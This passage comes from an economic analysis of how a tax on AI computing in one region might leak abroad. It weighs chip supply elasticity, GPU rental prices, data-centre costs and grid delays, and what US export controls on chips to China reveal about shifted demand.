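But IFP did not measure how anyone responded to a change in price. Full factories show that output could hardly have risen in 2026, while the effect of a tax depends on how far output would fall. The H200 episode doesn't show that either, because other customers were already waiting to buy at the going price. Without that queue, Nvidia would have had to cut its prices or order fewer parts.

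There are also reasons to discount the evidence a little. IFP wrote the report to inform what it calls an "America First" compute policy and relied heavily on press reports and on what companies told investors. A chief executive who tells investors that demand is three times capacity risks little if the figure is too high. Still, buyers' large advance payments and the squeeze on gaming chips also suggest that supply is tight, so it is reasonable to treat supply in 2026 as almost fixed.

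### Orders years in advance

Nvidia has committed to buying much of its supply well in advance. These commitments totaled about $50 billion in October 2025, according to a filing that IFP cites. Nvidia reported $119 billion for April 2026 and $279 billion for July, with memory accounting for most of the increase. Jeong (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원*, attributes the July total mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Shilov and Schilling (in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*) both reported that the total reached $390 billion in November.

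Nvidia's fiscal years end in January. Its July figures divide the payments as follows.

| Fiscal year | Supply and capacity commitments |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

About 96 percent of the total falls due by January 2029. Kress told investors in November that some agreements run to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

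Since Nvidia has to pay for these parts anyway, a tax is unlikely to reduce output much in its first year. Nvidia could ask suppliers to postpone deliveries, and they might agree while memory is scarce, since they could sell it to someone else, possibly another AI chip designer.

Despite these commitments, Nvidia likely still has some room to order less. According to Kerravala, it expects growth of roughly 75 percent in fiscal 2028. If its revenue grows that fast and its gross margin stays near 75 percent, supplying its products that year will cost it at least about $180 billion. The July commitments for that year cover less than half of this amount. Nvidia has since added a net $111 billion in commitments for all years combined, so the share covered is probably higher now.

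Commitments also don't determine which chips Nvidia makes. TSMC's customers reserve capacity long before they decide what to make with it, which is how Nvidia could switch from H200s to Vera Rubins within weeks. If a tax reduced American demand for one model, Nvidia could use the same capacity to make a model that sells better abroad.

### Slowing the expansion

Over one to three years, suppliers can respond by changing how much capacity they add. IFP says TSMC's customers usually begin talks about advanced capacity two to three years before production, and some pay in advance. In March, memory makers were negotiating only 6 to 12 months ahead, but Nvidia's later contracts have lengthened that horizon. Buyers face similar delays. SiliconANGLE reports that Huang said in August that land, power and buildings for data centres are often "two to three years out". Foreign developers may therefore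 lack the space to install many more chips right away, however cheap they become.

The industry is growing so fast that suppliers could cut later output substantially by delaying expansion, without closing any factories. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, the computing power sold grows by 8 percent a month, so delaying the whole expansion by a month would lower sales at any later date by about 7 percent.

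That is a large effect compared with what the leakage formula requires. In the example with a 20 percent tax on three quarters of the market, a supply elasticity of 3 meant that world purchases fell by 8.5 percent and leakage was 5.5 percent. At Epoch AI's growth rate, that fall equals a delay of about five weeks. With an elasticity of 0.2, leakage was 47 percent and the delay would be nine days. Part of the growth comes from faster chips, which don't depend on new factories. If only half the growth comes from making more chips, the delays would be twice as long, but ten weeks is still short compared with the years it takes to build factories.

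A small supply response would be enough to reduce leakage, but suppliers may not respond. A memory maker will delay a factory only if it expects lower prices or unsold output. With orders far above capacity, it might expect to sell everything the factory can make, with or without the tax. A temporary tax would also do little, because factories operate for many years. Virginia's tax, for example, expires in 2028, before a factory opening in 2029 would produce anything. A permanent tax in a region that buys three quarters of the world's chips would be much more likely to affect investment.

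Epoch AI's figures can't be used to estimate the elasticity of supply, because the rapid growth they show combines the response to price with better technology and investments that companies planned years earlier. Annual growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, possibly because AI companies could at first take capacity from phone and PC makers but now depend more on new factories.

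### Slower progress in chips and algorithms

A lasting tax could also change what researchers work on. Carbon economists have found that such a change can lower leakage. *Carbon leakage revisited* (Di Maria and van der Werf, 2008) models two countries, only one of which caps its emissions. If the direction of technical progress is fixed, emissions always leak to the other country. If inventors can choose between technologies that use a lot of energy and technologies that use little, the cap changes which inventions are profitable, and both countries adopt the results. Leakage is then generally lower, and it can be negative if demand for energy, relative to other inputs, is elastic enough.

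*Spill or leak?* (Gerlagh and Kuik, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion using a general equilibrium model in which energy-saving technology spreads across borders. Leakage falls as more of the technology spreads, and moderate spillovers can make it negative. Gerlagh and Kuik emphasise this spread, whereas Di Maria and van der Werf emphasise the choice of what to invent.

The closest equivalent for AI is an algorithm that needs fewer chips for the same result. A compute tax would encourage developers to look for these, and foreign developers would probably copy many of them. But such algorithms also make AI cheaper, and if foreign demand grows enough in response, foreign compute use will rise. When an algorithm halves the compute needed for each task, total compute use falls by 19 percent if the demand elasticity is 0.7, but rises by 23 percent if it is 1.3. Even if compute use falls, the risk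 from dangerous models may not, because the same number of chips can now train a more capable model.

Lower expected profits weaken the case for spending more on designing the next chip, because a design costs about the same whether it sells one million copies or two million. In the fixed-supply example, the chip price falls by 15 percent. If Nvidia bears the whole fall and its costs stay at a quarter of the old price, its profit falls by 20 percent even though it sells as many chips as before. With a supply elasticity of 3, its profit falls by 12 percent. The incentive to develop better chips is therefore weakest when supply is fixed, which is also when leakage is initially highest.

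Nvidia could easily afford to continue its research. Its results show that it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, about three times its total operating expenses of $9.2 billion. If it cut research, the reason would be lower expected returns, not a lack of cash. Kerravala describes a product roadmap already set through 2028, so a tax introduced in 2027 would mainly affect chips from 2029 onwards. TSMC and the memory makers may be more sensitive, because they have to pay for new factories as well as research.

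Even a small slowdown in chip progress would eventually cancel the discount that the tax creates for foreign buyers. Suppose that computing power per dollar normally improves by 30 percent a year, and that the tax reduces this to 28 percent everywhere. With a supply elasticity of 1, the tax initially makes chips 6.2 percent cheaper for foreign buyers. After about four years, slower progress has offset that discount, and computation then costs them more than it would have without the tax. If progress slows by only 1 percentage point, this takes about eight years. Both slowdowns are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how chip progress responds to sales.

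In the extreme case, the long-run supply curve slopes downwards, because a larger market funds better designs and more efficient factories. A tax that shrinks the market then makes computation more expensive abroad, so leakage through the price channel is negative. This is plausible in theory, but it would be unwise to design a tax around it.

### Supply elasticity by horizon

The ranges below are judgements of how much chip output would respond to a moderate, lasting fall in price that begins while factories are running at full capacity.

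| Time since the tax took effect | Supply elasticity | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one year | 0 to 0.2 | Full factories and binding orders, with some scope to move wafers and memory to phones and PCs |
| One to three years | 0.2 to 1 | Nvidia can order less beyond its commitments, and suppliers can delay expansions |
| More than three years | 1 to 5 | Suppliers can decide how many factories to build and replace |

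The evidence is strongest for the first year, since an elasticity much above 0.2 is hard to reconcile with unfilled orders at all three bottlenecks. The range for one to three years depends on how quickly investors would react, and the shortage gives them a reason to wait. For later years, there is little evidence except the general expectation that companies build fewer factories when they expect lower prices. The upper limit of 5 could be too low if new factories cost about the same to build however many the industry needs, or too high if a few specialised suppliers, such as makers of bonding machines, can't easily expand.

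The table excludes slower chip progress because it changes the quality of chips, which an elasticity for the number of chips doesn't capture. Slower progress would reduce leakage further after several years.

The first-year estimate would also change if the AI boom ended before a tax began. Factories would then have spare capacity, and prices might already be close to the cost of materials, power and labour. If demand fell further, owners would quickly shut down production lines, so supply could be more elastic in the first months of the tax than the table shows for the first three years.

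## What compute costs and how buyers respond to its price

Developers who rent chips benefit from a lower chip price only if rents fall too. How much more computation they then use depends on their elasticity of demand, which the earlier examples assumed to be 0.7, and on whether there is a data centre with enough electricity to run the extra chips.

### Rents since 2023

The longest public price record is for the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives two series, both in dollars per chip per hour. One covers one-year contracts and comes from surveys of cloud companies and their customers. The other is a composite index of current market prices that gives extra weight to the largest clouds.

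| Period | One-year contract (middle half of prices) | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | no figure |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

The midpoint of the one-year range fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, a drop of 44 percent. Cloud companies had spare chips and competed hard on price. Most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling, because Nvidia's newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

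Instead the midpoint rose by almost 40 percent in five months. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), coding agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) added to demand. Memory prices soared at the same time, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which left developers with fewer chips to rent.

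For newer chips, the best record for 2026 is the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. Tunguz, a technology investor, reports that Ornn's rental price for the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. The B200's premium over the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80, so the H200's price rose from about $2.03 to $3.15. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (Jeong, 2026) reports that by 7 September the index stood at $6.75 for the B200, $4.56 for the H200 and $3.28 for the H100. In six months, the B200's rent had nearly tripled and the H200's had more than doubled.

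Tunguz notes that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in B200 rents. Companies release models so often that some of this is bound to be coincidence. But rents doubled in about six weeks, which shows how fast they can react to demand.

Rents for the newer chips were even higher in late November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for the B200, $6.88 for the H200 and $2.95 for the H100. It doesn't name its index, so part of the difference from Ornn's September figures may come from how each index measures prices. The H200 figure had also risen 14.7 percent in one week.

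### Advertised and negotiated prices

SemiAnalysis' composite index stayed at about $2.80 while contract prices rose by almost 40 percent, in large part because cloud companies leave their on-demand prices unchanged for long periods. On-demand customers rent capacity without a long commitment. When demand rises, the companies' chips are rented out first, and the companies raise the price only once they expect the chips to stay fully rented. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, so few new customers could get the advertised price.

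Most rentals by value are on longer, privately negotiated contracts, and advertised prices can be far higher. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, collected posted prices from 52 providers and found that the largest clouds list the same chip at three to six times the lowest price among neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). The two figures come from different samples, so the 29 percent gap does not measure the typical discount.

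A compute tax would probably first shorten queues abroad, then lower prices in new contracts there, and finally lower advertised prices. A researcher who tracked only advertised prices could miss much of the leakage.

Developers on long contracts would have to wait for the benefit. In August, Ornn's analysts estimated the price of a five-year contract at 54 percent of the one-month price for the B200 and 44 percent for the H200 (Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*). These are estimates rather than offers, but they imply that rents will fall steeply anyway. For the B200, the implied rent in the fourth and fifth years is 31 percent of the one-month price.

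### How a chip price reaches the rent in a slack market

When cloud companies have spare chips and keep adding more, competition pushes chip rents towards the cost of providing a new chip. A fall in the chip price then lowers the rent in proportion to the chip's share of that cost.

Most of the figures needed to estimate this share are in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The study uses an estimate that IT equipment makes up about 70 percent of the capital cost of an AI data centre, and also cites a Bank of America estimate of 80 percent. It writes off the equipment over 4 years and the rest of the capital cost over 15. It cites an estimate by New Street Research, an investment research firm, that the yearly cost of the equipment is about seven times the electricity bill.

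The table applies these figures to every $100 spent on building and equipping a data centre. It leaves out staff, maintenance and the return that investors expect.

| Item | Capital cost | Useful life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $70 | 4 years | $17.50 |
| Building, power and cooling systems | $30 | 15 years | $2.00 |
| Electricity | none | none | $2.50 |
| Total | $100 | | $22.00 |

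IT equipment includes AI chips, servers, networking and storage. Assuming chips account for three quarters of the equipment cost, they cost $13.13 a year, or 60 percent of the total. A 15 percent fall in the chip price then saves $1.97 a year and lowers the cost of chip time by 9 percent. The reduction is 6 percent if chips are only half of the equipment cost, and 12 percent if the price of all IT equipment falls by 15 percent. Starting from Bank of America's 80 percent makes little difference.

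So foreign renters would pay perhaps 6 to 12 percent less, even if competition made cloud companies pass on the whole saving. They would also have to wait until cloud companies had installed enough of the cheaper chips to push rents down. In a severe glut, rents can fall further and sooner, towards the running cost of the chips already installed.

### What happens to rents in a shortage

When every chip is rented out, the rent depends far more on what customers will pay than on what the chips cost. In early 2026, owners of H100s could charge 40 percent more for a new contract, even though they had already bought their chips. SemiAnalysis points out that higher rents widened the margins on installed chips and gave cloud companies a reason to order more.

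If Nvidia charges 15 percent less but ships no more chips, the number of chips for rent stays the same, and so does the rent. The cloud company keeps the saving. Foreign developers that buy their own chips get the discount, but renters benefit only once somebody else gives up capacity.

A compute tax could free up capacity very quickly, depending on who owes it. Suppose developers in the taxed region owe tax on all the chip time they use, wherever the chips are. They rent less, and cloud companies offer the unused time to foreign developers at a lower price. As in the earlier example with fixed supply, a 20 percent tax lowers the pre-tax price by 15 percent and foreign developers use 10.5 percent more, but these changes now apply to all the chips in data centres, not only to a year's output.

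If a government taxes data centres on its own territory, as Virginia does through its electricity tax, the owners of installed chips can't avoid the tax. They keep the chips running as long as the rent covers the tax and the running costs. The world supply of chip time for rent therefore stays the same, so rents don't change and foreign developers get no discount. Leakage through the price channel is zero at first. Later, companies may install new chips in other countries, but that is leakage through relocation, not through chip prices.

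### Estimates of how buyers respond to price

Few people have looked for a demand elasticity for AI computation, and some of those who have study cryptocurrency. Bitcoin miners earn rewards by doing calculations that have no other use. Some designers want miners to do useful work instead, such as the matrix multiplication on which AI models run. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) shows that this could raise total electricity use. The mining reward would subsidize useful computation, making it cheaper, and if demand is elastic enough, the extra computation would use more electricity than the old mining did. For small rewards, the threshold elasticity is about 1.

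Hull and Sattath found no estimate for matrix multiplication and fell back on three studies of ordinary cloud computing, where customers rent virtual machines (shares of a server that behave like separate computers):

- Jiang, Lee and Zomaya estimated an elasticity of 1.2 in 2013 for EC2, Amazon's early cloud service.
- A 2026 study found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines. Only one category, of large customers, was slightly above 1.
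- Brand and colleagues estimated about 0.5 in 2025, in a market where customers could choose between on-demand machines and cheaper spot machines, which a provider can usually take back at short notice.

These elasticity estimates could be too high or too low for the price channel. When the price of one type of virtual machine rises, some customers switch to another type or another cloud company, which raises the measured elasticity but leaves total computation almost unchanged. A compute tax would change the price of AI chips generally, leaving less room for switching. Studies that follow customers for a short time could give estimates that are too low, because they miss new products that people would build if computation stayed cheap for years.

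Researchers have mostly assumed an elasticity for AI itself. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) add AI computing to a model of the American energy system in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*. They use an elasticity of 0.7, based partly on studies of internet services, and also try 0.2 and 1.2. Electricity demand changes by no more than 5 percent across the three values, so they conclude that price has little influence. But elasticity only matters when the price changes, and the effect could be small because the price of computation changes little in their scenarios. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026) assumes an elasticity above 1 for running AI models, so that total spending rises when the price falls.

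SemiAnalysis takes the opposite view and calls current demand "relatively inelastic (for now)". It argues that AI tools return 5 to 10 times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. That is probably right for the most valuable uses. But a price change mainly affects uses that are barely worth paying for, and we can't tell how many of those there are from a high average return.

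Nobody can estimate the elasticity from 2026 rents either. In Ornn's data on the A100, a chip from 2020, the capacity that cloud companies listed for rent grew by 13 percent between March and September, and the share that customers had rented rose from 74 to 90 percent. Rented capacity therefore grew by about 37 percent, even though the rent rose by 20 percent. Demand had grown at every price, which hides whatever effect the higher rent had on how much customers rented.

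### From cloud time to chips

The cloud estimates measure the response to the price of computer time, but the leakage formula uses the response to the price of chips. In a slack market where chips make up 60 percent of the cost, a 1 percent fall in the chip price lowers the rent by 0.6 percent, so we multiply the cloud elasticity by 0.6. The table applies this conversion to the estimates Hull and Sattath collected, assuming a quarter of the market is untaxed.

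| Elasticity for cloud time | Elasticity for chips | Leakage if supply elasticity is 0.2 | Leakage if supply elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 27% | 7% |
| 0.63 | 0.38 | 32% | 9% |
| 0.94 | 0.56 | 41% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 47% | 15% |

The earlier examples applied 0.7 directly to chips, which corresponds to the top of this range. If 0.7 is instead the elasticity for cloud time, the elasticity for chips is 0.42, and leakage falls from 47 to 34 percent at the lower supply elasticity. The supply elasticity still affects leakage more than the demand elasticity does. Moving from the lowest to the highest demand estimate roughly doubles the leakage rate, while switching between the two supply elasticities changes it by a factor of three or four.

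The cloud estimates describe how much computation people use, which depends on all installed chips, not only the latest purchases. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reported, about 60 percent of installed computing power is less than a year old. To raise the total by 6 percent in the first year, foreign buyers would therefore have to buy 10 percent more chips than planned. This temporarily pushes the elasticity for purchases back up to about 0.7, but only if the buyers have somewhere to put the chips.

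### Demand for frontier training

None of these studies measures demand for training the most advanced models. The developers of these models rarely rent virtual machines. They own chips or, according to SemiAnalysis, sign contracts of four to five years for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts and often help to design them. Such buyers are few, each deal is large, and the price is usually private. Their revenue and the capital they raise have also grown so fast that it would be hard to isolate the effect of price even with complete data.

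Reasoning about budgets narrows the range of plausible elasticities a little. A developer with a fixed training budget buys 17.6 percent more computation when the price falls by 15 percent, which is an elasticity of about 1. A developer that has filled its data centres can't buy more chips until it has room for them, so its elasticity is close to zero. Elasticity could be above 1 if cheaper computation brought in new competitors, or if developers spent more to keep up with rivals who had also become better equipped. For the next year or two, most foreign frontier developers probably have an elasticity closer to zero, because power and sites are limited.

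Smaller developers and companies that run existing models can respond sooner because they use shorter contracts and can run many of their tasks on old chips. Ornn calculates that the older A100 generates text more cheaply than the H100 on one open-weight model. When rents fall, a foreign company could therefore run such models more without access to the newest hardware. Much of the early leakage might be extra inference, with little extra training.

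### The value of electricity

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a new 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. They assume that the owner fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips, replaces them every four years and initially earns $10 per chip-hour, with 70 percent of the capacity in use. The model counts revenue and costs over twelve years, plus a resale value at the end, and discounts them at 6 percent a year. In the model, the US data centre is worth about $10 billion.

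A year's delay lowers that value by $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity lowers it by $441 million, and losing the typical state tax breaks lowers it by $338 million. A 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, of which buyers pay 60 percent, lowers it by $172 million, about as much as a three-month delay.

SemiAnalysis estimates that 100 megawatts is enough for about 48,000 chips of the latest generation. At the $30,000 per chip used in the earlier examples, a 15 percent discount would save a foreign builder $216 million before tax, roughly the cost of a three- to four-month delay under these results. If the discount also applies to the two later sets of chips, the saving is worth about $520 million today, close to the cost of a year's delay.

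A site worth $10 billion gets built with or without that saving. If these values are right, almost every builder abroad who can get power already wants to install as many chips as that power can run, at the current price. A discount would then mostly increase the builders' profits. Shortening the wait for power would increase the number of chips they install by more than a discount would.

But the $10 billion depends heavily on the assumed rent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used the cheapest on-demand offer they found in May, $10.50 an hour. Ornn's price for the B200, a similar chip, had been $4.95 a few weeks earlier. In the model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds 8.5 percent to the data centre's value. If the relationship is roughly linear, halving the rent cuts the value to about $1.5 billion, and a lasting discount of $520 million on chips becomes important to the decision to build.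 The withdrawals that SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026, when servers became more expensive, suggest that equipment prices were already decisive for some cloud companies. By late November, rents were near $10, which made the assumed rent look much more reasonable.

A tax that pushed rents down would also hurt the owners of foreign data centres. By the same rule, a lasting 15 percent fall in rents would reduce the value of the site by about a quarter, or $2.5 billion, far more than the owner would save on chips. Foreign developers who rent would gain at the owners' expense. The owners might then build less, which would limit leakage in later years.

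### Who has room for more chips

Few places outside the United States have large AI clusters. The European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's advanced AI computing power, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no publicly known major clusters operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Export rules limit what Chinese developers can buy.

Building new data centres takes years. The model's estimates run from the approval of a project to the day the first chips start work.

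| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates run from when the developer has its permits and a plan for power to when the first chips are switched on. Reaching full capacity takes about another year. If a tax took effect in January 2027 and a foreign company had a project approved that month, it could switch on its first chips in November 2028 in the Emirates or in July 2030 in Germany. The estimate for the Emirates ignores the recent war with Iran. In the model, a prolonged war would move the country from first place to sixth as a location for data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines for countries other than the United States, because they found fewer comparable projects there.

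The grid causes most of the delay. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and British projects outside Scotland can wait five years or more for a connection. Some companies install gas turbines on site, which shortens the estimated wait in the United States from 30 to 18 months.

In the example with a million chips a year and fixed supply, the untaxed region installs 26,250 more chips because of the tax. These chips need about 55 megawatts, on top of the roughly 520 the region had already planned for its 250,000 chips. Supplying ten percent more power at short notice would be hard in countries where developers are already queueing for connections. Some data centres may have spare capacity because their chips are late, and others can replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. Cheaper chips would make early replacement more attractive, so computing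 power could grow somewhat faster than the electricity supply.

If half of foreign demand comes from buyers who have no room for another chip, leakage falls from 34 to 21 percent, assuming a demand elasticity of 0.42 for everyone else and a supply elasticity of 0.2. If no foreign buyer has room and chip output is also fixed, nothing leaks, but the tax doesn't reduce computation either, just as a worldwide tax wouldn't.

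Time therefore has opposing effects on leakage. Foreign buyers have the least room for extra chips in the first year, when supply is least elastic. By the time they have built more data centres, supply has also become more elastic.

Renting avoids much of this limit. A chip that a developer in the taxed region stops using already has a building and power. If the tax falls on the user, a foreign developer can rent that chip over the internet within days. For inference, the distance may slow responses, and some customers have to keep their data in their own country. Training is less sensitive to distance, so a foreign laboratory could run its next training job in Texas while its own government was still waiting for electrical transformers.

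## What past shocks to chip demand show

Since 2018, three government policies and one software change have each removed a large amount of demand for chips or other traded goods. The United States barred China from buying the best AI chips, and its tariffs raised the cost of many imports. China shut down its cryptocurrency mines, and the cryptocurrency Ethereum changed its software so that it no longer needed graphics cards. Each offers some evidence on whether prices fell and whether buyers elsewhere used more, though none was a compute tax.

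### Export controls as lost demand

For a chip seller, an export ban works like a very high tax on one region's purchases. When the ban covers China, Chinese buyers drop out, the seller needs other buyers for the chips they wanted, and the rest of the world is like the untaxed region. The United States first restricted AI chips in August 2022, widened the controls that October, and tightened them again in late 2023. Each time, Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence even for the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia was selling in China.

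The H20 episode is useful because it was sudden and left Nvidia with unsold stock. In the quarter when the licence requirement arrived, Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s and could not deliver another $2.5 billion. Washington began to issue licences in July, according to Fortune (2025), but NVIDIA (2025) reported no H20 sales to Chinese customers in the three months to 27 July. It did sell about $650 million of H20s meant for China to one customer elsewhere, equal to only about 9 percent of Chinese demand in the quarter when the requirement arrived.

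Nvidia didn't publish the price. It had written down its H20 stock in the spring, and this sale let it reverse $180 million of that charge. If the $180 million was the full cost of the chips, Nvidia earned a 72 percent margin on them, about the same as on its other sales, so it can't have discounted them much. If the write-down covered only part of the cost, the margin was lower.

Other buyers may have gained more from freed factory capacity than from leftover stock. Sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, grew 17 percent in the same quarter, but Nvidia was expanding Blackwell production anyway. In the clearest case of freed capacity, which IFP described, Nvidia moved production from H200s to newer chips while Chinese orders stalled in early 2026.

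### A forecast that nobody could test

In the SemiAnalysis report *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) tried to predict where chips would go under a much broader rule, the Framework for AI Diffusion. The rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries faced a cap of about 50,000 H100 equivalents each for 2025 to 2027, with larger amounts for approved companies.

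Patel and colleagues thought the caps might barely reduce total chip shipments. American cloud companies would take over some foreign projects and build others at home or in allied countries. Data-centre owners would lose out in places like Malaysia, where about 3 gigawatts of capacity was under construction. Patel and colleagues were in effect forecasting leakage close to 100 percent, in the opposite direction from the leakage a compute tax would cause.

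They were less confident that Western buyers would take the chips that China itself could no longer buy, and answered "likely not" because H100 rents were already falling fast. When no other customers are waiting, someone has to cut prices to sell the chips, or makers may produce less instead.

The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply. H100 contract rents kept falling until October, but competition among cloud companies and the arrival of better chips are enough to explain the decline, even if no chips were diverted from China.

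### What trade data can and can't reveal

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the EU's Joint Research Centre, studies four rounds of export controls between June 2020 and November 2023. It uses monthly data on exports from the United States, the EU and five Asian economies in 32 product categories, from raw materials and manufacturing equipment to finished chips. It compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of uncontrolled products and exports to destinations the controls did not cover.

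American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of roughly 4 to 7 percent would have had the same effect. That implies that sales fall by 3.5 to 6 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, a much stronger response than the elasticities of 0.5 to 1.2 for cloud computing. The two estimates measure different things, because a Chinese importer can switch from American chips to other suppliers' chips without using fewer chips overall.

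The replacement was clearest in equipment. Exports of chipmaking machines to China from the other economies rose by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year, with the EU's up 139 percent and Japan's up 65 percent. Their chip exports to China rose at first, then fell below their earlier path after about eight months, and showed no significant change on average. Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment to China fell, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American industry.

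These results concern where China bought its imports, and the method can hardly show whether other countries got more or cheaper chips. The statistical model removes any change in a given month that is common to all destinations for one exporter's sales of one product. If losing Chinese orders led American sellers to cut their prices everywhere else, the model would treat that cut as background. If sellers diverted chips from China to other countries, the 21 percent gap would include the rise elsewhere as well as the fall in China.

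The product categories are also so broad that a customs code for processors covers both AI chips and cheap chips for household appliances. Most of Nvidia's chips ship from Taiwan, not the United States.

### The licence rule of January 2026

The rule that reopened the Chinese market a little in January 2026 is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To qualify, a chip has to fall below set limits on computing performance and memory bandwidth, which admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Blackwell. Besides the promises about American orders and factory capacity that IFP examined, exporters must meet three conditions that affect volume and cost:

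- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

If an American compute tax cut American purchases of an eligible chip by 100 units, the volume cap on exports to China would drop by 50. This would matter little for the H200, because Americans have already bought most of the H200s they will ever buy, and those past shipments count when the cap is calculated.

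The 25 percent charge comes from a separate measure, an import duty that has applied to the chips since 15 January. The chips incur it because they must enter the United States for testing. Importers normally get a refund of duty on goods they re-export, but EY (2026) notes that the proclamation rules this out. The duty therefore works as a charge on exports to China.

Few H200 chips have reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing has restricted imports. The first deliveries arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026).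 Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

These figures don't fit together well. At the reported price of $27,000, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 chips, far fewer than 600,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources may have exaggerated. Either way, chips in a warehouse add nothing to compute use anywhere. In a model with only buyers and sellers, they would have gone to the next customer.

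### Two prices for the same server

The controls have split the market, and prices are now far higher in China than in the United States. A server with eight B300 chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China, cost about 4 million yuan on the Chinese black market at the end of 2025, and the price more than doubled in the next six months (TechNews 科技新報's *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026)). *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million in November, five to six times the American price. Even the H200, which Nvidia could sell legally, was expensive. A Chinese university's purchase in October listed two at 437,350 yuan each (EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026)), more than twice the reported price of $27,000.

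At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the black-market price at the end of 2025 was under $600,000, close to what Ferreira's figures imply for an American buyer today. A fall in the world price might well have reached Chinese buyers through smugglers then, but it would hardly reach them now. If a compute tax lowered the price of a $600,000 server by 15 percent, a smuggler would save $90,000 on a server that sells for about $3 million in China. Even if the smuggler passed on the whole saving, the Chinese buyer would pay only 3 percent less. The smuggler would more likely keep it, because ways to get servers past the border are scarce.

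Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad until recently. In November Nvidia began to hold overseas cloud partners to a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese use (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). A week later, a new US government rule required overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and required extra licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The rule's stated aim is to stop companies getting round the export controls by renting (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

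If the rule pushes Chinese renters out of Malaysian data centres, more chips should be available there for other customers, and rents outside China should fall. Rents have moved as expected so far, but two or three weeks of data can't separate the rule's effect from ordinary movements in a market where weekly changes of 5 percent are common. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 percent in the second half of November, while American rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 (方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*). But the American fall began before the rule, and rents for the similar B200 were rising in late November.

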